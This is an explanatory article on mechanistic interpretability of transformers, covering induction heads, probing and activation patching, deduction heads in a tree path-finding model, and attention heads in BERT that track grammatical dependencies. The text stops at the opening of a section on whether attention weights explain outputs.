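# Symbol-like processing in transformers: what mechanistic studies show about entity tracking and syntactic parsing

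## What would count as symbol processing in a transformer?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments and predicts the next one. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, trained mostly on this task using very large amounts of text. Nobody writes a grammar into them, or a record of which character in a story owns what. In older work in artificial intelligence and linguistics, by contrast, researchers wrote down discrete symbols, such as words or logical variables, and explicit rules for combining them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) traces this tradition back to Pāṇini's theories of language around 500 BCE.

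A transformer contains only long lists of numbers, yet it does well at language, mathematics and programming, which had seemed to require symbols and rules. One possible explanation is that training produces something within those numbers that works like symbol manipulation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have looked for such mechanisms. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a symbol, but researchers can investigate this empirically without settling that dispute. They need to specify what a mechanism would have to do for a description in terms of variables and rules to be accurate, and what kind of experiment could show that it does.

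### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Each token has its own learned vector, called an embedding. At this stage, the vector for *cats* is the same in every sentence, except that some models add information about position.

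The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, the vector after layer l is

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the output of the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from other positions. m(l) is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Its input is the vector after the attention output has been added. The formula leaves out a normalising step that rescales the vector before each part uses it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

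Since every step is an addition, the final vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers have written. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128, so different heads can read and write in different parts of the space without interfering with one another. One vector can therefore hold both the meaning of *cats* and a mark that *cats* is the subject of its sentence. Finding word meaning in a vector does not count against an abstract mechanism, because a head may read only the part that carries the mark.

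### What an attention head computes

Each layer contains one or more attention heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs add up to a(l). A head has four learned matrices, WQ, WK, WV and WO. The first three turn the residual stream at each position into a query q, a key k and a value v. The head then computes

A(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ]

h(i) = WO × Σj A(i, j) v(j)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product q(i) · k(j) is large when the query at position i matches the key at position j. Softmax converts these match scores into attention weights that sum to one, and the head adds the weighted mixture of values, after a last transformation by WO, to the stream at position i. In a model that predicts the next token, j runs only over position i and the positions before it.

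The formula contains two separate operations. Elhage and colleagues call them the QK circuit, in which queries and keys determine where the head reads from, and the OV circuit, in which values and the output matrix determine what it copies and in what form. To show that the two are separate, they offer a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all attention weights, then run again with those attention weights held fixed. In an attention-only model, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

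This split matters for symbol processing because it makes something like a variable possible. A head could select a position by a general criterion, such as "the word just before" or "the subject of this verb", and copy whatever word is there.

Training does not necessarily produce heads that use the split in this way. In models with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that amount to large tables of word combinations. One head raises the probability of *mind* after *keep … in* and of *bay* after *keep … at*. Because it stores where to read and what to output separately, it must also raise the probability of the incorrect *keep … in bay*. Such a head encodes facts about particular words and contains no variables.

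### Induction heads

A second attention layer allows a different kind of mechanism, the induction head. Suppose the text contains a token A followed by a token B, and later A occurs again: A B … A. An induction head makes B more likely as the next token. It does so with the help of another head in an earlier layer:

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head reads from the position just before and adds information about A to the residual stream. The vector at B now carries B's own identity and that of its predecessor.
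2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from A. Its keys draw on the predecessor information, so the best match is the position of B.
3. The value and output matrices copy B's identity from there and raise the logit of B.

One layer is not enough because B and the second A initially share no information, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this account in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by changing the architecture so that each head could blend the key at a position with the key at the previous position. This builds in the function of a previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally gain little from a longer context, then showed the sharp improvement that otherwise appears only in deeper models.

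The strongest evidence that the mechanism does not rely on knowledge of particular words comes from tests on random tokens. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though the statistics of English could not help. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this behavior. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to the token B that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token A, and its output raises B's logit. They write that this rule "applies regardless of what A and B are". Using a similar test, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 such heads in larger, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

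Matching in a transformer, however, is a matter of degree because it depends on a dot product, whereas in a textbook symbol system two tokens either are the same symbol or are not. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an induction head as attending to whichever earlier token is most similar to the current one, and Olsson and colleagues suspect that many induction heads in large models complete patterns whose elements are similar rather than identical. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that, besides heads that copy tokens verbatim regardless of meaning, language models develop concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning and matter for tasks such as translation.

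### Cats chase dogs

Repeating a sequence requires much less than representing who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the sentence *cats chase dogs*. A common working assumption in interpretability is that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. If *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], then *dogs jump* is [2.6, 1.5]. But sums do not depend on order, so *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* would receive the same vector, although they describe different events. Addition would also fail to distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4.

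A symbolic description distinguishes fillers from roles. Fillers are the elements, and roles are the places they occupy. In *cats chase dogs*, the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. Binding links each filler to its role so that the pair can be recovered later. Roles act as variables, since any noun can be the subject. Rules refer to roles and apply regardless of the filler, as in "the subject of *chase* is the one doing the chasing". Cognitive scientists have proposed several ways to carry out binding with vectors, including tensor product representations.

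There is a cheap way out that would not deserve the description. A network could learn one unanalysed vector for *cats-as-subject* and another, unrelated one for *cats-as-object*. Sums of such vectors would keep the two sentences apart. McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely in large models, since it takes a separate vector for every combination of word and position. It would also leave the network with nothing to say about a word it had met only as an object and now meets as a subject. Telling the two sentences apart is therefore too weak a criterion, and a useful set of tests has to exclude the cheap solution. Five will serve for the mechanisms that follow:

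1. Word-independence. Where the rule calls for it, the mechanism does the same thing whichever word fills the slot. A head that locates the subject of a verb should locate *cats* and *senators* equally well. Word identity may still matter to what the head copies.
2. Binding. The pairing of filler and role, or of an entity and its property, is recoverable afterwards. A list of the words present is not enough.
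3. Separability. An experimenter can change the filler and leave the role alone, or the reverse. In one experiment by McCoy and colleagues, an edit to the representation of *the clever doctor helped the lawyer* moved *clever* from the subject to the object, and the network went on as though its input had been *the doctor helped the clever lawyer*.
4. Causal use. The model's output depends on the mechanism, and changes in the predicted way when the mechanism changes.
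5. New fillers. The mechanism works for fillers, or for combinations of filler and role, that it has not met before.

Induction heads meet these standards fairly well. They work on sequences of random tokens, which is evidence that they don't depend on particular words and can handle new fillers, though every token in such a sequence is familiar and only the combinations are new. The evidence for causal use is good in small models, where Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads one by one and saw the benefit of a longer context shrink. They did not do this in their largest models, so the evidence there is only correlational for their wider hypothesis that induction heads account for most of what large models learn from context. The evidence for binding is limited. The vector at B holds the pair A and B, but the only roles are "before" and "after", so induction heads follow a rule with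 variables that is much simpler than the structure of a sentence with a subject and an object.

### Three grades of evidence

Studies of transformer internals rely on three kinds of observation, and they differ in how much they can establish.

The weakest evidence is a visible pattern. Researchers plot a head's attention weights over a text and notice, say, that verbs attend to their objects. Such plots are a good source of hypotheses, but a large weight need not mean a large effect, because the weight is multiplied by the value vector before anything reaches the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads without a match attend to the first token of the text by default, and the values at such default positions are small, so the head moves very little information despite the high weight. A plot can also hide the cause of a pattern. The plot for an induction head shows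 it reading from B, but not that it finds B with the help of a different head one layer earlier. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews a longer debate on this point, including experiments in which very different attention patterns led to the same predictions.

A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's vectors, gives a more definite result. Brinkmann and colleagues gave a small model trees written as lists of edges, and trained a linear probe to identify the edge A–B from the vector at the position of B. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. That layer had evidently brought the information about A to the position of B.

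A probe cannot show whether the rest of the model uses the information it decodes. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined this with synthetic tasks and recurrent networks, an older architecture, and concluded that networks encode linguistic properties incidentally, so high probe accuracy does not show what a network relies on. The probe may also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has encoded. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that probes can reach high accuracy even on randomly assigned labels, which is why careful studies report such a control. Low accuracy does not prove that a property is absent either, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Finally, a probe tests only for the properties its designers chose, a limitation that *Probing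 Classifiers* (2021) regards as inherent in the method. For example, a probe for parse trees can show whether parse trees are decodable, but not what else the model might be computing instead.

To learn what information a model uses, researchers have to intervene on its activations. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation with the one from another input and measure how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with the saved one. If this raises the logit for "Paris" relative to the logit for "Rome", the activation carries information about the landmark that the model uses. Repeating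 this across layers and positions shows where that information affects the output.

The second prompt determines what such an experiment traces. Patching with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the language of the prompt, not the landmark. Choosing a second prompt is harder for binding. Swapping the nouns in *cats chase dogs* keeps the same words, but it changes both the word at the first position and the filler of the subject role, so patching there cannot separate the effect of word identity from that of binding. Experiments on binding need more carefully chosen pairs of prompts, or edits to only part of a vector.

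The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run without it tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an output requires two components together, restoring only one has no effect, but damaging either one does harm. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one works, but damaging only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda add that real models contain backup heads, which partly compensate when an experimenter disables the usual ones, so a component can look less important than it is. In one study they cite, the backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

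Patching therefore supports a claim about the activations, prompts and measure that the experimenters chose, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the method or measure can change the interpretation. Joshi and colleagues add that showing one set of components produces an effect does not show that no other set would, so the data usually don't justify calling it "the mechanism". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several interventions that agree: patching restores the behaviour, removing the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and these results hold on examples not used to find the circuit. Few claims about language models fully meet that standard. Even Barez and colleagues, who advocate for the field, say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

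## What algorithm did the tree-search transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues learn?

Small models trained on a single artificial task can come closer to that standard, because researchers can generate as many matched inputs as they need and always know the right answer. Brinkmann and colleagues trained such a model to find paths in trees, then explained layer by layer how it does so. The model's vocabulary consists of numbered nodes and a few punctuation marks, so the study does not test grammar, word meaning or coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The study is valuable because it gives an unusually complete account of how a transformer applies one rule several times, each time to the result of the previous step.

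### The task

A tree is a set of nodes joined by edges that run from parent to child. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, and in the binary trees of this study, a node has at most two children. Brinkmann and colleagues generated random trees with 16 nodes and chose a leaf, a node without children, as the goal. Each prompt lists the 15 edges, followed by the goal and the root. The model must then output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

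In one example from Brinkmann and colleagues, the root is 10, the goal is 9, and the correct output is 3, 1, 15, 9. The first node is the hard one because the root has two children, 3 and 14, and neither edge indicates which one leads to 9. The model has to trace the connection before it produces its first token, and it cannot write out intermediate steps.

The model has six layers with one attention head each, vectors of length 128, and 1.2 million parameters. It trained on 150,000 trees with shuffled edges and scored 99.7% on 15,000 trees it had not seen. Memorisation cannot explain that score, since a single chain of 16 nodes already allows 16! labellings, or about 21 trillion.

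The model's algorithm starts at the goal and climbs the tree, a strategy known in symbolic AI as backward chaining. Climbing avoids the choice between children that going down would require, because each node has only one parent.

### One small tree, layer by layer

Take a tree with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 3→5 and 5→6, with root 1 and goal 6. Listed from the leaves upwards, the prompt is

5→6, 3→5, 3→4, 1→3, 1→2 | 6 : 1

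The model's next token follows the final 1, so the answer has to take shape in the vector at that last position.

The head in layer 1 copies the first token of each edge into the vector at the second. The vector at →6 then holds both 5 and 6, the vector at →5 holds both 3 and 5, and so on. The same head also copies the goal, 6, into the vector at the last position. In both cases it finds the token to copy by its position, regardless of which node it names.

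Probes confirm that layer 1 does both jobs. After this layer, a probe can read the whole edge from its second token. At the first token, the F1 score rises only from 0.13 to 0.19, because that position cannot attend to the token after it. The score for reading the goal from the last position rises from 0.03 to 1.00.

The later layers contain what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. Each takes the node that the previous layer wrote, finds the edge in which that node is the child, and copies the parent. A deduction head therefore completes A B … B with A, whereas an induction head completes A B … A with B. Deduction heads depend on layer 1, which has already put the parent where they can find it by searching for the child.

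| Layer | Where the head at the last position reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal slot | 6 |
| 2 | the edge 5→6 | 5 |
| 3 | the edge 3→5 | 3 |
| 4 | the edge 1→3 | 1 |
| 5 and 6 | no further climbing needed | – |

After layer 4, the last position holds 6, 5, 3 and 1, which is the whole route in reverse. The procedure has not used the dead ends 2 and 4. The correct output is 3, the node just below the root, but the paper does not isolate a circuit that selects it from the four. After the model outputs 3, the procedure runs again from the new last position and yields 5, then 6.

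In general, the head in layer l writes the node l − 1 edges above the goal. Six layers can therefore climb five edges.

### Swapping activations between trees

Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing to test whether the heads work as the table describes. This method is related to activation patching, and it replaces an activation with another that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right.

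According to the hypothesis, the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, and nothing else in its output matters. In the small tree, that node is 3. The head should also write 3 in another tree where the goal is 9, the parent of 9 is 8, and the parent of 8 is 3. An experimenter can therefore replace the head's output in the first tree with its output in the second, and the model should still answer correctly. If the output also carried other information that later layers used, such as the identity of the goal, the swap would make the model less accurate.

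The score measures how much of the model's performance survives:

recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct token a high probability. L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. With this model's vocabulary of 35 tokens, L_random is about 3.56. If the intact model had a loss of 0.02 and the swap raised it to 0.10, the score would be 3.46 / 3.54, or 98%. A score of zero means the model does no better than uniform guessing after the swap. The score can fall below zero if the model gives wrong tokens high probabilities.

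For paths of up to five edges, the swaps preserved close to 100% of the model's performance. On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers do, but it failed for the last two layers. Swapping the outputs of heads in those two layers made the model give wrong answers with high confidence, so on long paths these heads must do something other than move one more edge up the tree.

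### Paths of more than five edges

A path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges, three times as many as the climb can cover. The model handles longer paths by climbing from several nodes at once. The extra climbs take place at positions whose original tokens the model no longer needs, such as the commas, the bar before the goal, and the first token of each edge, which layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens because the model uses them as working memory. In layer 1, a register token receives a node of the tree. The deduction heads then climb from that node at the register's position, just as they climb from the goal at the last position.

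The final layers merge the resulting partial paths, which are held at different token positions. Suppose that the last position holds B→C→G, where G is the goal, and a register token holds A→E→B. Both paths contain B, so copying the second into the last position gives A→E→B→C→G, which extends the path up the tree by two edges in a single step.

The goal comes after these register tokens in the prompt, so it cannot influence where they start. Their starting points follow fixed preferences. Across 1,000 trees, the register at position 36 usually started from node 6, and started from another node mainly when node 6 had not yet appeared in the list or was a leaf. Brinkmann and colleagues traced such preferences to the layer 1 head, whose query and key matrices match the vectors of certain positions with those of certain nodes.

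Two experiments support this account. A probe on the register tokens after layer 4 recovered the predicted partial paths with an F1 score of 0.93, although the researchers had derived those predictions from the attention patterns. In a causal test, they replaced the register vectors after layer 4 with vectors from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect at five, and a significant effect on longer paths, which the climb from the goal cannot fully cover.

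The partial paths do not explain all of the model's performance on long paths. The model also has a fallback, which Brinkmann and colleagues call one-step lookahead. At the last position, the heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each of these edges raises the logit of its parent node and lowers the logit of its child node. The model also lowers the logits of nodes already on the path.

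In the small tree, with the model at the root, the heads read the edges 3→4, 3→5 and 5→6. If each contribution counts as one unit, node 3 gains two, node 5 gains one and loses one, nodes 4 and 6 each lose one, and node 2 does not change. The model therefore favours 3 over 2 without tracing a path to the goal. It would favour 3 just as much if the goal were 2, so this is only a heuristic of favouring a child that has children of its own over a leaf. The heuristic often works when the path is long, because a long path leaves few of the 16 nodes for side branches.

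Probe scores match the timing, with an F1 score for reading the current node's children from the last position of 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing experiment but left intact what the last two heads read from the edges and the register tokens, the model kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths.

### How symbol-like is the computation?

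The deduction heads meet several of the criteria from the previous section. They apply the same rule to whichever of the 16 nodes is current, the pairing of parent and child can be recovered from a single vector, and the output depends on the mechanism. The scrubbing result is also good evidence that a head passes on a node's identity independently of the tree it came from. Brinkmann and colleagues do not report the complementary test, which would be to insert a different node and check that the model's path changes accordingly.

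Other parts of the mechanism look less like a symbolic program. One register token is biased toward node 6, which violates word-independence, since a rule over variables would treat all node numbers alike. Every test tree also reuses the 16 labels from training, so the tests show that the model can handle new combinations of labels but not whether it can handle new labels. A program would store the climbing rule once and repeat it in a loop, but a transformer has no loop. This model had to learn a version of the rule in each of several layers, which is why the climb stops after five edges. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why transformers have trouble with recursion.

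The input format made the task easier by giving each node two tokens, one for when it appears as a parent and another for when it appears as a child, so 15 and →15 are separate vocabulary items. This resembles the shortcut of giving *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* unrelated vectors, because the experimenters had already supplied the roles. Brinkmann and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

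Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, retrained the model with one token per node, so that it had to infer each node's role from its position in the pair. The retrained model reached 99.9% accuracy, and they report that the original findings held.

Maltoni and Ferrara also corrected two other problems. The original paper describes its 99.7% accuracy as the share of complete paths, but the published code scored individual tokens. The 99.9% in the new experiment does refer to complete paths. The program that generated the trees also leaked a clue, because any edge whose parent lay off the main path ran from a lower-numbered node to a higher-numbered one. Removing this clue made little difference to path-finding. But when they trained the model only to answer whether the goal was reachable from the root, removing the clue lowered accuracy from 80–90% to 50–60%,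 close to chance. The earlier score had come largely from the numbering, which shows that a model can score well on a symbolic task without learning the intended rule.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analysed only prompts in backward order, with the edges nearest the leaves first. The order matters because a register token can only use edges listed before it. They mention preliminary signs that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with different register tokens. There is also evidence that the model merges partial paths and that this affects its output, but Maltoni and Ferrara note that nobody has yet described the exact circuit.

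### Did other models learn the same algorithm?

The most closely comparable study is *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, by Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024). They also trained six-layer models with one head per layer, but on directed acyclic graphs, where a node can have several parents, so climbing from the goal also involves choosing between parents. Their models had to name only the next node on a path to the goal, and each position could attend to the whole prompt, including later tokens.

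Their models learned a different algorithm, although it shares an element with the merging step that Brinkmann and colleagues found. Each node's vector stores a set of nodes reachable from it. In every layer, attention finds a node at the edge of that set and adds the set stored there. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can record that node 5 is reachable from node 1. This happens for all nodes at once, and the sets can double in size with each layer, whereas a climb from the goal gains only one edge per layer.

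Saparov and colleagues used a method that could also reveal algorithms they had not guessed in advance. They altered individual attention weights and input tokens to find which operations affected the answer, rebuilt a graph of the computation for each of 2,000 inputs, and then checked whether path merging explained it. Path merging explained almost all examples in the trained models, but not in an untrained control model. The merging was not always as efficient as possible, since attention heads often combined smaller sets than the largest available.

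Theory supports the idea that a transformer can implement doubling. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct transformers with k layers that look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, for k of three or more. Six layers give nine steps, compared with five for the simple climb. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ma and Sojoudi also note that trees largely remove the need for search, because at most one path connects any two nodes. In a general graph, an algorithm has to remember where it has been and back out of dead ends. By that standard, the model of Brinkmann and colleagues follows a chain of parents and does not search.

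Whether a model learns any such algorithm depends heavily on its training data. When Saparov and colleagues trained models on simple random graphs, most examples needed only one or two steps of lookahead, and the models failed on deeper ones. Models trained on a balanced mixture of depths scored nearly perfectly. But training succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and neither larger models nor written-out intermediate steps solved the problem. Models had the same difficulties when the edges were written as sentences of the form "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus." *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) also reports that models rely less on heuristics when their training graphs stay within the distance that their layers can cover.

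Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the easy examples. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a centre. They trained each model on a single branch length, with only the first node of the path as the answer. An eight-layer model learned the task for branches of three steps but failed at four. Where it succeeded, its attention was concentrated on the route between target and source. This suggests a backward strategy like the one in trees, though attention patterns alone are weak evidence. Fine-tuned GPT-4o reached five steps. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few worked examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

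The model of Brinkmann and colleagues handled much longer paths, probably because, as Maltoni and Ferrara suggest, it was trained to predict the whole path. That target includes easy predictions near the goal as well as the hard one at the root, so the model could learn to climb a short way from the goal and then extend the climb. In Maltoni and Ferrara's experiments, the model first became accurate on the nodes closest to the goal and only later on those further away.

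The task is also much easier if a model may write the path backwards. Maltoni and Ferrara found that a two-layer model reached only 54% when it had to go from root to leaf, but 99.7% when it could go from leaf to root, after just two passes through the training data. When it works backwards, the model can start each step from the token it has just written, so it no longer needs a separate layer for every edge. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) applies the same idea to one-layer transformers, which first write the path from goal to root and then reverse it.

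*Spectral Journey* (2025) found that a transformer predicting shortest paths relies on distances between learned embeddings rather than following edges one after another. The paper itself contrasts this mechanism with the layer-by-layer climb. It is harder to describe as a rule over discrete symbols, even though the task is just as symbolic. A model's success on such a task therefore does not show which kind of computation it used.

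None of these studies found deduction heads in a large language model trained on ordinary text. The nearest evidence is in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026), which gave pretrained models logic problems in a symbolic format and let them write out their reasoning. At each decision, such as which premise to use next, patching about 3% of the attention heads into a corrupted run restored most of the correct behaviour. The heads that fetched the relevant facts and rules were in earlier layers, and their contribution was spread more widely. A small group of heads can evidently steer a step of deduction in a large model, but these models wrote down their steps, whereas the tree model had to finish climbing the tree before it produced any tokens.

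## Do attention heads follow grammatical relations?

Brinkmann and colleagues gave their model a tree as a list of edges. A sentence has a tree structure too, but nothing in the text marks the edges, so a language model that uses them has to infer them from the words and their order. Attention heads are an obvious place to look for this, because each head links pairs of words.

Linguists call the edges dependency relations. In *the bird builds ugly nests*, every word except *builds* depends on another word, its parent:

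| Word | Parent | Relation | Where the parent stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | bird | determiner | next word |
| bird | builds | subject | next word |
| builds | – | root of the tree | – |
| ugly | nests | adjectival modifier | next word |
| nests | builds | object | two words back |

A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated in this way. It supplies the right answers against which researchers score a head.

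### How to score a head

Much of the early work used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learns to fill in hidden words in a text, so its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of its 144 heads as a ready-made classifier. For every word, they took the other word to which the head attends most and checked it against a treebank. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, write the resulting score as

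accuracy = |{(i, j) in E : j = argmax A[i]}| / |E|

where E is the set of all word pairs that stand in a given relation, and A[i] is the row of attention weights from word i. In the example, a head gets credit for the object if *nests* attends to *builds* more than to any other word, however small the weight. Researchers compute the score in both directions, from dependent to parent and from parent to dependent. Since this method trains no classifier, it avoids the worry that a probe has learned the task by itself.

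A head's accuracy still needs a baseline. English determiners often stand directly before their nouns, so a head that always attends to the next word would do well on determiners without tracking grammar. Clark and colleagues therefore used the best fixed offset for each relation as the baseline. For objects, that offset is two words back, as in the example, and it is right 40% of the time.

Linking each word to the word it attends to most may not produce a complete parse. *Bird* and *builds* could attend most to each other, which leaves the pair cut off from the rest of the sentence. To extract a complete parse, researchers treat every attention weight as the strength of a possible edge and compute the maximum spanning tree, the tree that connects all the words with the greatest total weight. They then count how many of its edges appear in the treebank. The usual baseline is a tree that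 links each word to its neighbour.

### Specialist heads in BERT

On text from the *Wall Street Journal*, Clark and colleagues found that different heads specialise in different relations:

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary (*was* in *was built*) | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3% | 34.6% |
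| Adjectival modifier | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun compound | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The result for objects is the most impressive, because the distance between a verb and its object varies. The same head is also selective, since words that are not nouns mostly attend to a marker that separates segments of text. This marker seems to be a default position, like the first token for induction heads that find no match.

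No single head comes close to a parse, as the last row shows, but the heads do better together. Clark and colleagues trained a small parser that predicts each word's parent from a weighted sum of all the heads' attention weights, and it found 61% of parents. When the weighting could also depend on the two words involved, it found 77%. A parser that used only the words and the distance between them found 58%, so adding attention improved accuracy by 19 percentage points, but most of the combined parser's accuracy was achievable without it.

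The same scoring method works for coreference, where it tests whether a mention of someone or something attends most to an earlier mention of the same thing. One head was correct 65% of the time, compared with 27% for picking the nearest mention and 52% for picking the nearest one with the same main word. A simple system of hand-written rules did slightly better, at 69%. The head was particularly good with noun phrases. Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match synonyms, which would mean its matching depends partly on word meaning.

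Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the analysis on a larger BERT with 384 heads and on a related model, RoBERTa, ignoring the direction of each dependency. BERT's best head for objects scored 86.4%, against 40.5% for a fixed offset. In a network with random weights, the best head for objects reached only 12.9%, so BERT's score is probably not just luck from having many heads to choose from.

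When Htut and colleagues extracted whole trees, however, the best heads were only slightly better than the trivial baseline, even though the method supplied the root word. They concluded that BERT has specialist heads but no head that parses whole sentences. Probes had recovered much more syntax from BERT's vectors, so attention weights may show only part of what the model encodes.

### What further training changes

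Htut and colleagues also examined BERT after further training on two tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. The attention patterns stayed largely the same. The main exception was that training on the second task raised the scores for some relations between clauses by more than five points.

Training the model to parse has a much larger effect. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested a multilingual BERT on the same 1,000 sentences in 18 languages. Before any further training, the best single head for English recovered 47% of the edges in the parse trees, compared with 36% for linking adjacent words. After training on parsing, the best head recovered 71%. The German score rose from 49% to 76%, but the French score rose only from 41% to 45%, and the Japanese score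 fell slightly. The model had just trained on these treebanks, so the scores show that one head's attention weights can hold most of a parse tree, but they are weak evidence about new sentences.

When Ravishankar and colleagues updated only some of BERT's matrices, they got the most consistent gains from updating the values alone. This is surprising because attention weights come from queries and keys. However, the values in one layer affect the queries and keys of later layers, just as a previous-token head affects the keys of an induction head.

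The multilingual data also help to separate grammar from word order. A fixed offset finds 39% of subjects in English but only 10% in Hindi, where the object and its modifiers often stand between subject and verb. The same head scored 60% on subjects in English and 52% in Hindi, so it must be tracking more than distance.

### Why a high score can mislead

For other relations, distance explains most of a head's accuracy, so the score means little without comparison to a baseline that uses position alone. Clark and colleagues found a head that links verb particles, such as *up* in *give up*, to their verbs with 99.1% accuracy, but always choosing the previous word gives 91.4%. The head for noun compounds beats its baseline by 0.2 points.

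A relation can also be split among several heads. Limisiewicz and colleagues found one BERT head that links adjectives to nouns up to two positions away, and another, four layers later, that links them at longer distances, as in *a stable, green economy*. Objects showed a similar division. When they averaged up to four heads per relation, the score for subjects rose from 62.7% to 76.0%. Trees built from these averages matched 52.0% of the treebank's edges, compared with 37.4% when they used one head per relation and 35.5% for the trivial baseline. So looking at heads one at a time underestimates the syntax in attention. But this division also makes the heads less like rules over variables, since a rule for adjectives would not change with the number of words between adjective and noun.

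Conversely, one head can be the best for several relations. Clark and colleagues found that the same head was best for noun compounds, adjectives and two kinds of auxiliary verb. Limisiewicz and colleagues found similar overlaps in the multilingual model and noticed that the shared heads tend to point to the main word of a phrase, whether noun or verb. It would be wrong to call such a head "the adjective head", even if it scores high on adjectives. It may follow a more general or a cruder rule than the label suggests, and the score is not enough to determine which.

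Finally, a treebank follows conventions on which linguists disagree. In *cat is an animal*, the treebank that Limisiewicz and colleagues used makes *animal* the root, while BERT's attention fits an analysis with *is* as the root. After they changed this and two other conventions, the score for subjects rose from 70.1% to 76.0%. BERT was not trained on a treebank, so such a mismatch is not an error. But adapting the conventions to the model also makes a good score easier to get.

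### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even a head that tracks objects reliably might contribute little to the model's predictions. In 2019, researchers began to argue about whether attention weights explain outputs at all. They worked mostly with text classifiers, such as networks that label film reviews as positive or negative.

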